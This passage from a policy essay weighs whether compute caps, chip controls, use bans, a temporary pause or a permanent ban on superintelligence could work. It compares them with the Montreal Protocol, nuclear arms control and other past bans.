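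A CFC quota stays effective as technology improves because it limits the harmful substance itself. A tonne of CFC-11 destroys about as much ozone today as it did in 1987. If engineers find out how to cool a refrigerator with half as much, the quota becomes easier to meet and the permitted tonnes do no more damage. A compute cap limits only an ingredient of AI, so it weakens as better engineering makes every permitted operation more powerful.

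Members of the Montreal Protocol could therefore leave a limit unchanged for years without making it less effective, whereas a compute treaty would have to lower its limit often to remain as effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could lower the limit whenever a model reached a known level of ability with less computing. The European Commission can already update the threshold in the AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament. But each cut would extend the limit to companies and universities that had never been near the frontier, so opposition would probably grow.

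### Is narrower AI a good enough substitute?

The bans that lasted usually left people with another way to do the job. For superintelligence, the possible substitutes are specialized systems, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and the general models already on sale.

A ban that left existing models alone would not take away any product people use now, so in that respect it would disrupt customers less than most earlier bans did. Specialized tools could also provide much of what people hope to get from AI in medicine and engineering.

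Narrow AI tools, however, would be a poor substitute for the companies that would have to comply. Cotton growers wanted to kill insects, and methyl parathion did that at an acceptable cost. A company trying to build superintelligence wants a system that can do nearly any mental work, including work that nobody has specified in advance, which a set of narrow tools can't do. Unlike DuPont, the leading developers would also probably earn less from the substitute, because many small firms can make narrow AI tools.

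### Public worry without an agreed mechanism

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Those who said "too fast" probably have widely varying reasons, and a law that satisfied people worried about data centres' electricity use might do little about superintelligence.

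Most bans followed harm that had already happened, but the catastrophe that a superintelligence ban is meant to prevent has not. CFCs are a partial exception, but the governments that agreed to cut them had a well-tested chemical theory and models that predicted ozone loss from emissions. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such basis. There are no similar past events to count and no precise model, so the estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

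They are right about the forecasts, but this does not show that the risk is small. When EPA banned DDT on farms, it gave weight to a cancer risk that could not be quantified. But farmers would lose little by switching to substitutes, so the argument again depends on whether AI has substitutes.

An accident might settle the matter faster than research would. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of human challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. But he warns that such reactions are hard to predict or steer. After Chernobyl, much of the public wanted to abolish nuclear power instead of building safer reactors.

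### Money and military advantage

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. Korzekwa's main doubt about his own cases of restraint was that nobody could have kept most of the money at stake. He expected AI developers to keep a larger share of the money from AI.

AI is also more tempting to armies than gas and germ weapons were. Armies could do without those partly because they were unreliable, but AI can help with nearly everything an army does, from repairing trucks to choosing targets. Governments may still accept narrow limits. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government explained how this would work. The promise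 probably requires little of them, since few leaders want to hand such decisions to a machine.

Slowing AI itself would mean giving up far more. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that binds both countries. Penalties helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, but in that case a large group of members faced a shrinking number of outsiders. China could retaliate on roughly equal terms. A threat also would not remove China's reason for refusing, so the deal would have to give China a way out of second place.

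### Counting and inspecting chips

The supply of AI looks easier to control than that of most of the older technologies. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, one Taiwanese company manufactures most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company sells the machines that print their finest patterns. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains how a treaty could use this. Members would choose an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible and decide which types of chip count towards it. They would then have to show that any larger collection of those chips was not breaking the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues list ways to do it:

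- Manufacturers could register every chip, and sellers could check who was buying.
- A chip could run only while it held a licence, which would expire after a set amount of work.
- Chips could exchange data at full speed only within a small fixed group, so that nobody could join thousands of them for a big training run.

The registers could start soon, but the controls built into chips need more research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such controls as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Inspectors would have to find and watch the chips already in use, because those chips would lack the controls.

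Large numbers of chips can be smuggled despite export controls. The central estimate is that 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, nearly five times as many as the 10^26 run described above would need, although someone would still have to bring them together in one place or connect them over a distance. China did not cooperate with those controls. Under a treaty it had signed, its government could help look for smuggled chips, if it wanted to.

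Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Korzekwa points out that a nuclear power station is recognizable early in its construction, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. It is similarly hard to tell what a germ laboratory is being used for. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility, not objections about law, commerce and sovereignty. Similar objections have left the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors for half a century.

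### A finished model is a file

A trained model's weights fit on a few hard drives. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, and no inspector can confirm that every copy is gone.

A country that agreed to delete a forbidden AI model could keep a copy and have it running again within hours. Governments can undo many other violations by destroying weapons or closing factories. A country that has destroyed its landmines, for example, has to make new ones before it can lay any.

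Controlling chips would still help after a model leaked, because the copies need hardware to run on. Someone with 100 chips could run far fewer copies than someone with 100,000. This protection would shrink as chips improved and models needed less computing power to run. Training is therefore the last stage at which inspectors could hope to stop a dangerous model completely.

### The nuclear analogy

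Many of these plans are adapted from nuclear arms control, but would control chips instead of uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by pointing to the scale of the danger and to the military and civilian uses of both technologies. They also list differences: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has convinced governments of the risk.

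Uranium is easier to control than chips. It is radioactive, so inspectors can detect traces of it. The amount needed for a bomb is also fairly stable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has for decades used a working figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. But the computing needed for a dangerous AI model keeps falling. Hatz reports that even Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing, accept that copied model weights have no nuclear parallel.

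Baker, another researcher in the review, is more hopeful. He studied how well inspectors had verified nuclear agreements and concluded that the problems of verifying AI agreements might be no worse, provided that governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Developing them early matters because the efficiency gains leave less time to prepare.

The diplomatic history is more discouraging for a ban on superintelligence. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons, succeeded later, once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from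 getting the bomb.

A superintelligence treaty would have to come before anyone had the technology, and it could not let a few countries keep it, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. It therefore resembles the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, more than it resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which worked. One point in its favour is that no country would have to give up a weapon it already had, whereas in 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not.

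Hatz defends comparing AI with nuclear technology even where the two differ, because she thinks nuclear history provides useful concepts and warnings and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Those are good reasons to study it, but she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her sample leans towards people who find the comparison helpful.

### Is it practical to limit the spread of AI?

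Narayanan and Kapoor think controls of this kind will fail. They object to "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on publishing weights. They argue that many organizations have shared their code and training methods, and that a government can easily afford to train a leading model. In their view, as training gets cheaper, monitoring data centres becomes less practical, and officials would need increasingly harsh measures to keep up. The falling cap in the table supports this last point.

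*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that models with openly published weights are only months behind the best closed ones. One discovery that made training much cheaper could therefore defeat controls on AI, and a society that had relied on them would have no other protection. The paper favours investing in resilience instead, through defences that work no matter who has the AI, such as testing the security of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

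Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about bottlenecks seems too strong, given DeepSeek's trouble getting advanced chips. The gap of a few months between leaders and followers also depends on the leaders releasing better models that others can learn from. If a treaty stopped everyone who trains large models, including those who publish their weights, the followers would have nobody to catch up with. A rule that stopped only American companies would not have this effect. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare.

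Most of the remaining disagreement is about what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation looks appealing, and possibly even necessary, to someone who expects superintelligence, but they expect AI to spread slowly and remain controllable, like earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that does not refute it. A better reply is that resilience has a limit. A hospital can repair its software before criminals attack it with last year's AI model, but it is much less clear what would protect the hospital from a system that could outthink everyone defending it.

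### Banning particular uses

The closest precedent for a ban on specific uses of AI is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on chlorine, which bans the gas as a weapon but allows its other uses. Rules against police use of facial recognition similarly leave the technology on sale, so they are easy to define and require little of its makers.

Banned uses of AI can be harder to detect than chemical attacks. A gas attack leaves victims, and laboratories can often identify the chemical, whereas a face search may leave a record only on a computer that the police control. Bans on AI uses should work better when outsiders have a right to see the records and the user has something to lose, such as a conviction that a court might overturn. The agreement between Trump and Xi does not provide such access so far. Even a well-enforced ban on certain uses would not stop anyone from building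 a more capable system.

### Pausing for a time

A temporary pause in AI development would most resemble the 1974 halt in gene splicing. But the biologists had no products to sell, whereas AI companies have customers, investors and foreign rivals.

Ending a pause is also riskier for AI than it was for gene splicing, which did not become more dangerous while the biologists waited. If AI companies stopped large training runs for two years but kept making their methods six times more efficient each year, their first run of 10^26 operations after the pause would match a run of 3.6 × 10^27 operations before it. Capabilities could jump past several stages that researchers would otherwise have studied one at a time. To prevent this, a pause would have to restrict some research as well, or end with limits on training runs that rise slowly.

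Still, a short pause avoids some of the problems of a permanent ban. Efficiency gains have less time to undermine it, and a government that fears falling behind permanently may accept doing so for a year. Compliance would be easiest to verify in the first year or two, while training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips.

### Banning superintelligence for good

Mirror life is the closest match for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because neither exists yet and a first accident with either might be impossible to contain. But few people expect much benefit from creating mirror life, whereas companies are spending enormous sums to build superintelligence. The restrictions on mirror life are also too new to show whether they will last. Bans on human cloning have been in place longer, but few people wanted clones.

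A permanent AI ban would also have to be far more reliable than earlier bans. The ozone layer could withstand several years of illegal CFC-11 production. Korzekwa argues that someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one. But a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, so rules as effective as those for nuclear power could still be inadequate.

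Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. If 2 per cent of drivers keep using leaded petrol, a ban still delivers about 98 per cent of its benefit. Now suppose superintelligence is banned, but there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody secretly builds one. Over 30 years, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent. The yearly risk would probably also rise as the necessary computing became cheaper.

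An AI ban that failed after 30 years might still be worthwhile as a long pause, if researchers had used the time to learn how to control the banned systems. Someone would have had to fund that research while it was illegal to build the systems being studied.
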